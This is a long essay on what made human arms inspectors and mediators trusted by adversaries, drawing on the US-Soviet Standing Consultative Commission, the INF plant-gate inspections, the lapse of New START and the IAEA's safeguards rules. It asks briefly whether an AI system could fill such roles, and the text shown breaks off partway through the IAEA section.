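# What made human inspectors and mediators trusted by adversaries, and what an AI system could take over

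## What inspectors and mediators do, and what trusting them means

Governments and armed groups in conflict sometimes rely on outsiders for jobs that neither side would let the other do unwatched. Inspectors check whether a party is keeping an agreement. Diplomats from uninvolved countries carry messages, host talks or help to draft terms, and Red Cross delegates visit prisoners. Each adversary expects the other to cheat or do harm if it can, and some inspectors come from the adversary's own government. Letting such people in is dangerous, but states have done it, sometimes at the places they guard most closely.

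In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed three on-site inspections a year as part of a ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven. Some visits were necessary because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed on other matters, and the talks failed. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspection. Still, the two governments had been negotiating over the number of visits, which raises the question of why a state that expects spies would agree to any.

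### The jobs and their risks

Much of an inspector's work is bookkeeping and measuring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and international inspectors then check the accounts, take measurements on site, compare buildings with their declared layouts and monitor the facilities. Secret sites are harder to check, and there inspectors rely on tips from national intelligence agencies. Acton, in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014), sees the two kinds of organisation as complementary, because intelligence agencies are better at finding the first hint of cheating, while an international inspectorate can investigate on site because states see it as legitimate.

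A state that accepts inspections risks exposing its secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that a government has to reveal where its bases are to prove that they hold no banned weapons, which makes the bases possible targets in a later war. The inspected state also risks being falsely accused of a violation. The other state risks holding back its own weapons because inspectors missed a violation and wrongly gave a clean report.

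Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), model this problem as bargaining between a state that may arm in secret and a state that watches it. In each round, an arms programme succeeds with probability λ, which reveals it to everyone. If it is still unfinished, monitoring detects it with probability τ, so the chance of exposure in each round is λ + τ(1 − λ). Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1. With only its own spies and satellites, the watching state might have a τ of 0.2, which makes the chance of exposure 28 per cent. If inspectors raise τ to 0.8, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Roughly, an agreement holds when that chance, multiplied by what the cheating state would forfeit, exceeds its expected gain from arming.

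But inspectors may also recruit sources, help to organise a coup or collect targets for an air strike. Greater openness can therefore put the inspected state at a disadvantage in a war, perhaps one large enough to tempt the inspecting state to break the deal and exploit it. Coe and Vaynman conclude that no agreement is possible when no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other. Their model allows for missed violations but not false alarms, whereas real governments can be wrongly accused.

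A simpler job is carrying messages between adversaries. A protecting power, which is a state that looks after another's interests in a country where that other state has no embassy, can do this. Switzerland has been the protecting power for the United States in Iran since 1980. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland's good offices* (2025) describes a "postman service", which Switzerland provides only if all the parties agree. A go-between can distort a spoken message by softening a threat, for example, or by making an offer sound firmer than it was. An account of the work by Swissinfo, a Swiss news service, gives the rule as "Nothing of me should be in the message". A leak can do as much damage, especially on a back channel, a secret line of communication outside the official one, where the mere fact of contact may embarrass both governments.

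A facilitator arranges and hosts talks without pushing for terms of its own. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Good offices* distinguishes facilitation, in which Switzerland brings the parties together but stays out of the dialogue, from mediation, in which it joins the search for a solution. "Good offices" is the older diplomatic term for such services, from carrying messages to hosting talks. The Swiss also use it for mediation, while many lawyers reserve it for the more limited services.

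The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as helping parties, with their consent, to develop agreements that all of them can accept. Mediators are usually fairly free to decide who meets, when, and in what order. Their freedom to propose the terms of a deal varies, and can change as the talks go on. A party that listens to a mediator risks being advised to accept terms that sound fair but leave it exposed. The mediator may also let the other side infer how much more that party would concede.

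Prison visits carry a different mix of risks. The best-known visitor is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A government that lets the ICRC into its prisons risks the world learning what happens there. The other side, whose people are held there, has to worry that the visitors will see only what the guards prepared.

### Trust, and three beliefs behind it

Trust here means acting on someone's word, or giving someone access, when betrayal would harm you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes it in similar terms, as being open to betrayal while relying on someone to be both competent and willing to do a certain thing. This trust is usually specific, as in "A trusts B to do X". A government may trust an inspector to weigh its plutonium correctly but not to forget what was in the next building.

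Philosophers disagree about what must motivate a trusted person. Annette Baier thought it was goodwill. Russell Hardin thought it was self-interest, in that a trustworthy person wants the relationship to last and so takes the other's interests into account. Hardin's account applies more easily to hostile states, since it doesn't require assuming that a Swiss diplomat feels goodwill toward either government. The usual objection is that it describes only reliability, which people also expect of machines such as alarm clocks. But reliability may be enough for a government deciding whether to let inspectors into a site.

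A government that admits inspectors may be relying on any of three beliefs. It may think the inspectors are competent enough to tell whether a fermenter is making vaccine or a biological weapon. It may think they are honest and will report what they saw, and only to the people entitled to hear it. Or it may think they could do little harm even if they were incompetent or dishonest, because they will see only two buildings, under escort, and take no copies.

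The belief about harm differs from the others because it concerns the arrangement rather than the inspectors' character. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, this belief may even crowd out trust, because past some threshold, the more you monitor and constrain a person, the less you are trusting them. Daley wants this kind of constraint on the monitoring of large computing centres, because "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture". Daley says the inspected party should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

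Coe and Vaynman write that with enough monitoring there is "no need for trust", because each side would catch the other's cheating at once. That seems right about trust between the two adversaries, but they would still have to rely on the good faith of whoever does the monitoring and whoever decides what an ambiguous reading means.

### Neutrality, impartiality and independence

"Neutral", "impartial" and "independent" have different meanings, though people use them almost interchangeably. A neutral body takes no side in a conflict. An impartial one applies the same standard to every party, which may well mean finding against one of them. An independent one takes no instructions from any government. The ICRC's *Red Cross and Red Crescent Principles* describe impartiality as relief without discrimination. An ICRC research guide, *The Fundamental Principles of the International Red Cross and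 Red Crescent Movement*, treats impartiality as a goal of the work, and neutrality and independence as means of getting access to people who need help. United Nations guidance states that impartiality "is not synonymous with neutrality", because a UN mediator usually has certain universal principles to uphold and may need to tell the parties so.

During the Congo crisis, the three no longer coincided. In July 1960 the UN Security Council authorised Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General, to give the Congo's central government military assistance. That government then split into rival authorities, each claiming to be the real government and each supported by some UN members. Almost anything Hammarskjöld did would help one camp against another. The Soviet Union accused him of lacking neutrality, and Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries,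 there are no neutral men".

In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961), Hammarskjöld conceded that an official may have sympathies and ideals. The official must, like a judge, be aware of them and keep them from influencing his actions, and must follow the UN Charter, the law and the decisions of the UN's own organs. By this standard, he argued, he had remained independent and impartial, even though his decisions could not be neutral in their effects. He also argued that he could not avoid the problem by doing nothing, because the Council had properly taken a decision and he had a duty to carry it out.

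Hammarskjöld was defending his own conduct while under attack. A hostile government can see the outward checks he listed, but not an official's conscience. Those checks were private consultation with member states, advisory committees that included governments of opposed views, and full reports to the Council and the General Assembly. He admitted that even with all of them, an official would keep enough discretion to be accused of bias.

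Independence can reduce trust as well as build it. When governments were setting up the UN, one delegation proposed that each government approve the appointment of its own nationals to the staff, arguing that it would otherwise lack confidence in them. The great majority refused because they expected governments to use this power to put pressure on the Secretary-General.

### Where the trust might come from

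A government's belief that an outsider is competent, honest or harmless presumably has several sources. An obvious candidate is the outsider's track record, which parties use to predict its future conduct. Swissinfo, for example, traces Switzerland's reputation to its repeated service as a protecting power, not to mediation. Reciprocity gives each side the same rights over the other, and either side can withdraw the rights it has granted if the other misbehaves. A limited mandate, the written statement of what a third party may and may not do, gives the third party fewer opportunities to abuse its role. A committee of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, wanted its staff to prepare decisions "without suggesting what these decisions should be". Confidentiality lets a party show or say things that would hurt it if they became public.

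Accountability means that someone can correct, punish or remove the third party. Consent gives the parties a say in who comes and on what terms. According to the United Nations' guidance, they may grant it gradually and later withdraw it. Finally, the third party may have no stake in the result. Under the same guidance, a mediator should have no material interest in the outcome, but few states are wholly disinterested. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, for example, offers its services where they serve Swiss interests, including peace and security.

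These sources of trust support different beliefs. A long record is evidence of competence and honesty, while a tight mandate mostly limits the harm an inspector or mediator can do. The sources can also conflict, because a mediator who never talks about the work is hard to hold to account and leaves outsiders little record to judge by.

### Access without trust

The presence of inspectors proves none of this. A state may admit them under threat, as Iraq did after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, or because refusing would look like an admission of guilt. In either case, it may be sure the inspectors are spies but think keeping them out would be worse. Similarly, the United Nations cautions that parties who consent to mediation may not be fully committed to it.

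A state's refusal to be inspected is no easier to interpret, because the state may have no violation to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required because it feared they would reveal how weak its forces were.

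Scholars have looked for evidence of trust between states in cooperation, in talk of trust, or in governments knowingly accepting a risk. Keating and Ruzicka, in *Trusting relationships in international politics* (2014), object that those signs would also show a trusting relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union, which did not have one. They look instead at hedging, since a state that trusts another declines to insure itself against betrayal or drops insurance it already had. On that test, they find trust developing in the alliance between the United States and Japan.

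Inspection is a way to guard against an adversary, so the test of trust is whether the parties also guard against the inspector or mediator. For inspectors, this means checking whether governments repeat their measurements with their own instruments, and whether they loosen the escort rules once they are free to. It is also some evidence of trust when a party accepts a finding that hurts it, or asks for the same mediator again when others are available.

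Coe and Vaynman's history gives some reason for doubt. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could watch from outside with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, known as national technical means. The superpowers agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they judged the danger to their security fairly mild. Their consent seems to have reflected confidence that inspectors could do little harm more than a good opinion of the inspectors. That leaves open what happened after the inspectors arrived, and Wille, Simon and colleagues, in *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts*, question the habit of treating trust and conflict as opposites and ask how trust can emerge within a conflict.

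An AI system might one day check records for two hostile governments or carry offers between them. Which of these sources of trust could it inherit from the people and institutions that built them, and which could its designers copy?

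## How the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other

The United States and the Soviet Union had no neutral party to check their early agreements on nuclear weapons. Each watched the other with satellites and radars and asked in private about anything suspicious. From 1988, each also kept inspectors at the gate of a missile plant in the other's country.

The private questioning followed the two SALT I agreements of May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, since defences on one side would probably lead the other to build more missiles to get through them. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. The United States had decided in the mid-1960s to seek limits on launchers because its satellites could count silos more easily than missiles.

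The two countries raised questions about cheating in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which had no other members. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records its early work in detail. It is the transcript of a secret hearing that officials declassified, with cuts, within two months. The main witnesses were Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, and Robert Buchheim, who held the post at the time. No Soviet official testified, and Buchheim's government wanted the Senate to approve a new treaty, SALT II.

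### Two delegations and a privacy rule

Both governments saw a need for a permanent consultative body at their first round of talks in 1969, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the two sides would use the commission to discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". They could also volunteer information, discuss accidental interference with each other's satellites, agree on how to destroy surplus weapons and propose amendments. Graybeal thought the words about ambiguity mattered as much as those about compliance, because they let a delegation ask what something was without alleging a violation.

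Each side's delegation had a commissioner and an executive secretary, each with a deputy, and as many advisers as its government wanted. The delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, usually alternating between the Soviet mission and an annex of the American one, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The commissioners took turns chairing, each side paid its own costs, and any agreed record had English and Russian versions of equal standing. The commission had no vote or outside chairman, and it could not find either side guilty.

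The commission's members were not independent either. The American commissioner worked from instructions that the president had approved. Graybeal had spent fourteen years at the CIA before moving to the arms control agency, and he later returned to the CIA. G. I. Ustinov, the first Soviet commissioner, was a general. Both sides knew that each man represented a government that suspected the other.

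They spent most of their time on practical matters and only a small part of the sessions on disputes over compliance. In 1974, for example, they finished rules for dismantling old launchers, which required that rebuilding a dismantled site take longer than building a new one. Graybeal said the Americans got about 80 per cent of what they had first asked for.

Paragraph 8 of the SCC's regulations made its proceedings private and allowed the commission to publish them only if both commissioners agreed. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, took this to mean that Moscow could keep the results from the American public. Graybeal said it could not. While negotiating the rule, the Americans had made clear that neither commissioner could veto a U.S. government decision to release the results, or even the proceedings. Washington could therefore release them on its own, at the risk of a Soviet protest.

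In February 1978 the United States published a paper on SALT compliance. The Soviets objected in March and repeated that the proceedings should stay private. The Americans replied that the public needed some information, and by the time of the hearing the Soviets had not formally raised the matter again.

Buchheim thought privacy had made the exchanges unusually direct. By Buchheim's account, Americans were preoccupied with catching the Soviets cheating, and the Soviets were equally concerned with stopping Americans from calling them "liars and cheats" around the world. In private, the Soviets would tolerate almost any accusation, and the word "cheating" did come up. So each delegation had to trust the other only to keep complaints from becoming propaganda. It didn't have to believe the other's answers, because its own country would keep checking by satellite.

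### Fourteen complaints

Compliance questions first reached the SCC in early 1975, at a special session the Americans requested. Graybeal listed eight questions from the American side, in order of importance to American security, and five from the Soviet side. A State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing adds a sixth Soviet complaint, from 1978.

| Raised by | Question | What happened |
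|---|---|---|
| United States | Had the Soviets tested the radar of the SA-5 air-defence system against long-range missiles? | The activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it |
| United States | Were new underground silos for missiles? | Washington concluded that they were launch-control centres |
| United States | Was the new SS-19 missile too large? | It broke no agreed limit; the SALT II talks took up the definition |
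| United States | Were the Soviets dismantling old missile silos on time? | They admitted delays and later got back on schedule |
| United States | Was concealment of weapons programmes growing? | By early 1975 it no longer seemed to be |
| United States | Was a radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula at an undeclared ABM test range? | The Soviets acknowledged the range, and the two sides clarified the rule |
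| United States | Why was there a net over a test silo? | The Soviets removed it but denied that the agreement applied |
| United States | Had the Soviets wrongly reported the dismantling of ABM test launchers? | Washington asked for accurate reports in future |
| Soviet Union | Were shelters over Minuteman missile silos hiding something? | The Americans made them smaller, then stopped using them |
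| Soviet Union | Was Washington keeping the proceedings private? | The Americans defended their need to inform the public |
| Soviet Union | Could the United States reuse 177 old Atlas and Titan I launchers? | SALT II exempted them |
| Soviet Union | Was a radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, part of a missile defence? | The Americans explained its uses |
| Soviet Union | Had the Americans properly dismantled an ABM radar site in Montana? | They showed photographs from before and after |
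| Soviet Union (1978) | Could the new PAVE PAWS warning radars support a nationwide defence? | The Americans supplied technical details, and the Soviets took note |

The Soviets seem to have raised some complaints to balance the American ones. The 177 launchers had been out of use since 1966, and the US government had sold some of the sites to farmers and other buyers. Graybeal thought Moscow knew this and brought up the launchers partly to "keep the scorecard even". Buchheim agreed that the Soviets insisted on roughly equal numbers of topics from each side. If their own conduct was getting too much attention, they would find something for the Americans to defend. This was the least useful kind of reciprocity, but it may have had some value, because a government can answer awkward questions more easily when the other side has to answer them too.

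The first question on Graybeal's list concerned the SA-5, a missile system for shooting down aircraft. The ABM Treaty did not limit such systems, but it forbade both countries to test air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", because either country could otherwise turn its many anti-aircraft sites into a missile shield. During 1973 and 1974, the Americans saw signs that an SA-5 radar had tracked long-range missiles as they came down towards a test range.

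The Soviets might have been using the radar to measure the flight of their own missiles or to gather data for a missile defence. A real upgrade would have required many more tests and large, visible changes to the rest of the system, and those changes never appeared. The Americans had also weakened their own case by declaring in April 1972 that they would not count radars used for range safety or for measuring test flights.

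When the Americans did raise the matter, the Soviet side denied having tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and noted that the treaty did not restrict radars used for measurement. Graybeal admitted that the American declaration "may have hurt us". The suspicious activity stopped soon afterwards.

That was a limited success. The Soviets admitted nothing and may simply have finished their tests, but the United States got what it most wanted. In 1978 the two governments agreed on a fuller definition of testing in an ABM mode, and ten years later the Americans relied on it in another complaint, about radars near the city of Gomel.

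The Soviet complaint about the Minuteman shelters was the only one that Graybeal considered legitimate. Minuteman was the main American land-based missile. From 1962 to 1972, crews had worked on its silos under covers of 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet to keep the weather out while they modernised and hardened the silos. Between four and twelve shelters were in place at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks. The shelters hid this work from satellites.

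The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded national technical means. The Soviets thought the shelters over American missile silos could fall under this ban and should be removed. The Americans replied that the shelters only kept off the weather. This was probably true, but the Soviets could not confirm it by satellite. In early 1977, after both sides confirmed that neither should cover silos in a way that obstructed verification, the Americans cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviets said this was not enough. In November 1978 they added that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads. The Americans gave up the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II banned such covers for both countries.

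The United States was making the same complaint about the Soviet Union at the time. In early 1977, its satellites had spotted a large net over a Soviet test silo, and the Americans argued that hiding such work would reduce confidence in the agreements. That argument would have been hard to press while they kept a 2,700-square-foot shelter over a silo at home. Reciprocity changed what both sides did in this dispute, unlike in the one over the old launchers.

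### Asking without revealing how you know

A complaint reveals some of what the accusing side can detect. If Soviet officers learned which test the Americans had noticed, they might work out which tests the Americans had missed. Graybeal warned against letting the Soviets use the SCC to learn what intelligence sources the Americans had or how well those sources worked. He thought Soviet uncertainty about this was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

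The American procedure therefore started well before the matter reached Geneva. Intelligence agencies reported the activity, a group from several departments studied whether it raised a treaty question, and the president decided whether to take it up. Graybeal said the need to protect sources largely determined how the delegation put the question. A senior intelligence officer travelled with the delegation to advise on what it could safely say. Graybeal cited the SA-5 case as proof that the two sides could discuss and clarify a sensitive issue without exposing a source.

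Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising or defending a complaint. In an emergency, the president could still show photographs, as John F. Kennedy's government did during the Cuban missile crisis. But Graybeal expected trouble over telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends back during a test flight. Complaining that the Soviets had encrypted a particular channel would reveal that the Americans needed it. He therefore preferred a loosely worded ban on "deliberate concealment" to a list of channels. Precise limits could also show the other side how to design around them.

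The Soviet Union could check on the United States more easily than the United States could check on it. Graybeal noted that Soviet officials could read American magazines, look up a silo's sale in county records, or drive out to see the silo. American officials had far less freedom in the Soviet Union. The Soviets still insisted on verification by national technical means, and Buchheim said they would never accept that a treaty could rely on their reading *Time* magazine.

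### Did privacy hide violations?

Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had accused the Soviets in *Reader's Digest* of repeatedly and flagrantly breaking their treaties. In September 1979 the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson published a more specific charge about the Interim Agreement, which allowed the Soviets more than 740 submarine missile launchers only if they scrapped older launchers in exchange. The SCC's rules gave them four months to do this from when a new submarine left for sea trials. Anderson wrote that they had gone over the limit by August 1975, missed their deadlines and lied about it.

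Raymond McCrory, a CIA official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Anderson had confused two separate episodes. In 1975 the Soviets did exceed the limit of 740 launchers, but they had already begun dismantling 34 old ones. American analysts expected the Soviets to report six launchers above the limit. The Soviets reported 23, and the analysts then found that the Soviet figure was correct.

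In 1976 the Soviets failed to fully dismantle 41 old launchers on time. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and agreed to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until they had caught up. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence officer, thought the admission had been difficult for them and must have needed approval at the top. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the SCC's procedures and the only violation he knew of.

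Another of Anderson's claims was harder to dismiss. He reported that the Soviets said they had finished by June 1976, although American intelligence knew they had not finished until October. The State Department maintained that they had met the June date, and mentioned only minor departures from the procedures since then. Readers had little way of judging this because the procedures were secret at Moscow's request.

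Senator Edmund Muskie thought this was a general problem, because people were more likely to believe a specific charge that nobody answered than a general assurance that the SCC had resolved everything. Senator John Glenn suspected that a government that had put a lot into selling a treaty would not want to accuse its partner of breaking it soon afterwards, and that awkward findings might never reach the president. Graybeal disagreed, saying that anyone who believed in a treaty would want to raise doubts early, because unanswered doubts would grow and undermine it.

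The hearing also revealed a weakness in accountability. Six congressional committees received the understandings that the SCC reached, and the Senate's intelligence committee saw monitoring reports, but none of them received the minutes of the American meetings that decided which questions to raise. Congress could therefore check what the two sides had agreed more easily than it could find out which questions its own government had decided not to raise.

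The evidence from the 1970s supports the officials' side of the argument about Soviet conduct. The practices they questioned either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable explanation, and Buchheim said that none had affected the strategic balance. But that evidence came almost entirely from the people whose performance was in question. Privacy helped to solve the disputes but also made it hard to show anyone else that they had been solved.

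### Public accusations and the Krasnoyarsk radar

After 1981, Ronald Reagan's government took a view much closer to Laird's. From January 1984, it sent Congress a series of reports publicly accusing the Soviets of violating arms agreements. Meanwhile, American officials disagreed about what the SCC was for. A memorandum accompanying the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) described the government as "highly fractured" over its plans for the autumn session, as it had been for several years.

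One of the quarrels was over a Soviet proposal for an additional way to dismantle missile submarines. The State Department wanted to accept it in return for rules on converting bombers, which might force the Soviets to scrap up to 30 aircraft or an equal number of other weapons. The Defense Department refused to make concessions for something the Soviets were already obliged to do. The SCC could not compel anyone to comply, so in practice refusing to bargain left the violation uncorrected, despite the position's obvious moral appeal.

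The Soviets had six complaints of their own that autumn. They objected to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a nationwide missile defence, and to the modernisation of American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The two sides could still settle narrower matters. In June 1985 they had reached a common understanding about running air-defence and anti-ballistic missile equipment at the same time.

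The United States and the Soviet Union could not settle their dispute over a radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found the very large radar under construction in 1983. Such radars take years to build, and a country planning a nationwide missile defence would need them early. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet land.

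Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, contains the American reply, in instructions Reagan approved for a 1988 review of the treaty. According to the directive, the antenna's tilt suited it to watching the horizon, as a warning radar must. The radar would rarely see satellites in higher orbits, which other Soviet radars could track better. It also filled a large gap in the Soviet missile-warning network.

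The same instructions show how little the Americans now expected from private discussion. The delegation was to deliver its main statements exactly as Washington had written them, avoid technical talks and limit the review to a week. It was to argue that the SCC did not need its required second session that year. It could not accept wording that suggested the treaty was working well, or trade Krasnoyarsk for Thule and Fylingdales, as the Soviets might propose. It could accept only the demolition of Krasnoyarsk, including the explosive destruction of the foundations.

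By this time, even a visit did little to settle a dispute. American officials had visited the Gomel site in December 1987, and Foreign Relations of the United States records Washington's position that nothing they saw had changed its finding of a violation. The radars were not operating during the visit, but the Americans held that the Soviets had already broken the treaty by starting to install them.

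The Soviet government promised in September 1989 to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. The next month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was an open violation of the treaty and that the leadership had taken years to learn the truth. Former Soviet officials later said that the military knew the treaty did not allow a radar at the site but chose it to avoid the cost of building in the far north. If so, the radar was an early-warning station in a forbidden place, which fits the central American charge but does not support the wider suspicion that Moscow was preparing to defend its whole territory.

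Satellites found the radar and the Americans denounced it in public for years, so the SCC's privacy did not hide this violation. It also did not get an honest answer from the Soviets, who repeated the same false explanation in the SCC and outside it. Unlike the SA-5 radar tests, which a crew could stop quietly, a building of that size could not be removed without anyone noticing. The Soviets admitted the violation only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted new agreements that Washington said were impossible while the radar stood.

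### Inspectors at the factory gate

By then the Soviets had also accepted inspectors, after resisting them for years. In 1964 they had rejected an American proposal to freeze missile and bomber numbers, saying it required too much inspection. Graybeal suspected that they also disliked negotiating from weakness. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It let each country send inspectors to the other's missile bases and watch the missiles being destroyed. Each could also keep up to 30 resident inspectors beside one plant in the other country for up to thirteen years.

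The Americans chose to monitor the plant at Votkinsk, a town about a thousand kilometres east of Moscow, because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, so satellite images could not reliably show which was leaving the factory. The Soviets got to monitor the gate of the Hercules plant at Magna, near Salt Lake City in Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile.

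The treaty made inspection rights reciprocal. After the second year, each country would lose the right to keep inspectors at the other's plant gate if neither had assembled a permitted missile easily mistaken for a banned one for twelve months. The exchange was less equal in practice, because the Americans were watching a plant that still made such missiles, while the Soviets were watching one that no longer made Pershing motors.

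Most of the daily work was dull. The inspectors watched the gate around the clock and patrolled the perimeter. They measured any truck or railway wagon big enough to hold a banned missile and, if necessary, looked inside. At Votkinsk, they could have a missile canister opened eight times a year. They could not wander around the factory, and they needed their hosts' permission to travel in the surrounding area, where escorts could accompany them. This narrow mandate made it easier for the host government to admit people it presumably assumed were intelligence officers, or would at least report to them.

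Relations outside working hours were mostly friendly. The Soviet inspectors lived in an apartment complex in the Utah suburb of West Jordan, among American neighbours. The Americans in Votkinsk, a town previously closed to foreigners, got to know their escorts and some of the local people, and visited the house where Tchaikovsky was born. Inspectors on both sides still did the measuring and weighing throughout the thirteen years, and these friendly relations probably made the work more bearable.

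The most serious dispute began in early 1990 over X-ray equipment that the treaty allowed the Americans to install at Votkinsk, so that they could check a missile inside its closed canister. When the equipment was ready, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans meant to operate it and worried that the images would reveal more about the SS-25 than the treaty required. In March the plant sent missiles out by rail without letting the inspectors X-ray them. The inspectors could record and report the shipments but could not stop them. The United States protested, the two governments worked out operating rules, and the imaging went ahead.

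Both sides had a reasonable case in that dispute. Without an image, the Americans could not be sure that a closed canister held an SS-25, but an image that showed too much would have been espionage. The Soviets' willingness to settle suggests that they valued the agreement more than complete secrecy. They agreed only after fixing the rules for the machine's use, so the settlement does not show that they trusted the Americans with everything it could reveal.

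The INF inspectors left Votkinsk and Magna in 2001, when their thirteen-year term ended. Americans remained at Votkinsk under START I until that treaty expired in December 2009. Despite two decades of mostly uneventful inspection, Russia then refused to renew the arrangement, complaining that it had become one-sided because Russia had no inspectors at a comparable American plant.

### The end of New START inspections

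The next treaty, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it, while the hosts kept each warhead under a cover that concealed its design. A Bilateral Consultative Commission did the work that the SCC had once done. (The SCC itself had lost its purpose in 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty.)

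Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that the two countries still agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed. Washington tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington, Russia promised to respect the treaty's main limits but stopped carrying out its verification provisions and attending the commission. The United States called this unlawful and took countermeasures, including withholding information of its own.

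Reciprocity works only if each side wants what it stands to lose. By 2023 Russia seems to have valued access to American bases less than the pressure it could put on Washington over Ukraine, so American countermeasures did not bring the inspectors back.

The gap in inspections soon affected what Washington could say about Russian forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Satellite images can show the number of silos and submarines, but not the number of warheads on a missile, which inspectors had been checking.

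In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for one more year after the treaty expired, but without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Washington said it would seek a better one instead (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, noted that the two countries, which hold about 90 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, now had neither binding limits nor inspections.

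On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

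## The International Atomic Energy Agency's rules and record

Unlike the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna, who worked for rival governments, inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may not take instructions from any government. The agency's member states founded it in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody used that technology for military purposes. These checks, which the agency calls safeguards, grew after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the agency check their nuclear material.

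A state that admits the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors gets no right to inspect anyone in return. The agency therefore needed another way to make its visits tolerable, and it relied mainly on a narrow mandate.

### What inspectors may see

The rules are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), a model text better known as INFCIRC/153. Their stated aim is to detect in good time if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. The agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms for plutonium, roughly what a first bomb would need.

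The main method is accounting. The state measures what enters and leaves each part of its nuclear plants and reports the changes every month. From time to time the operator also measures everything actually there, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 30. The books show 110 kilograms. If the operator finds 109.6, then 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for, which may only reflect imperfect measurements. The agency therefore has to give the limits of accuracy along with the figure. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals help to compensate for this uncertainty by showing whether anyone has moved or opened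 a container since the last visit.

Inspectors can take their own measurements and get duplicate samples, but on routine visits they may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. Their time is also capped, at about 50 working days a year for one inspector at a reactor. For a plant handling plutonium, the annual cap is 30 × √E days, where E is roughly the number of kilograms, or 450 days if that is more. This cap rises more slowly than the amount of plutonium, from 600 days for a plant with 400 kilograms to 1,200 days for one with 1,600 kilograms.

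The host usually gets a week's notice of an inspection, or 24 hours at the most sensitive plants, although the agency can make some routine visits unannounced. State officials may escort the inspectors but may not delay them. The inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the staff.

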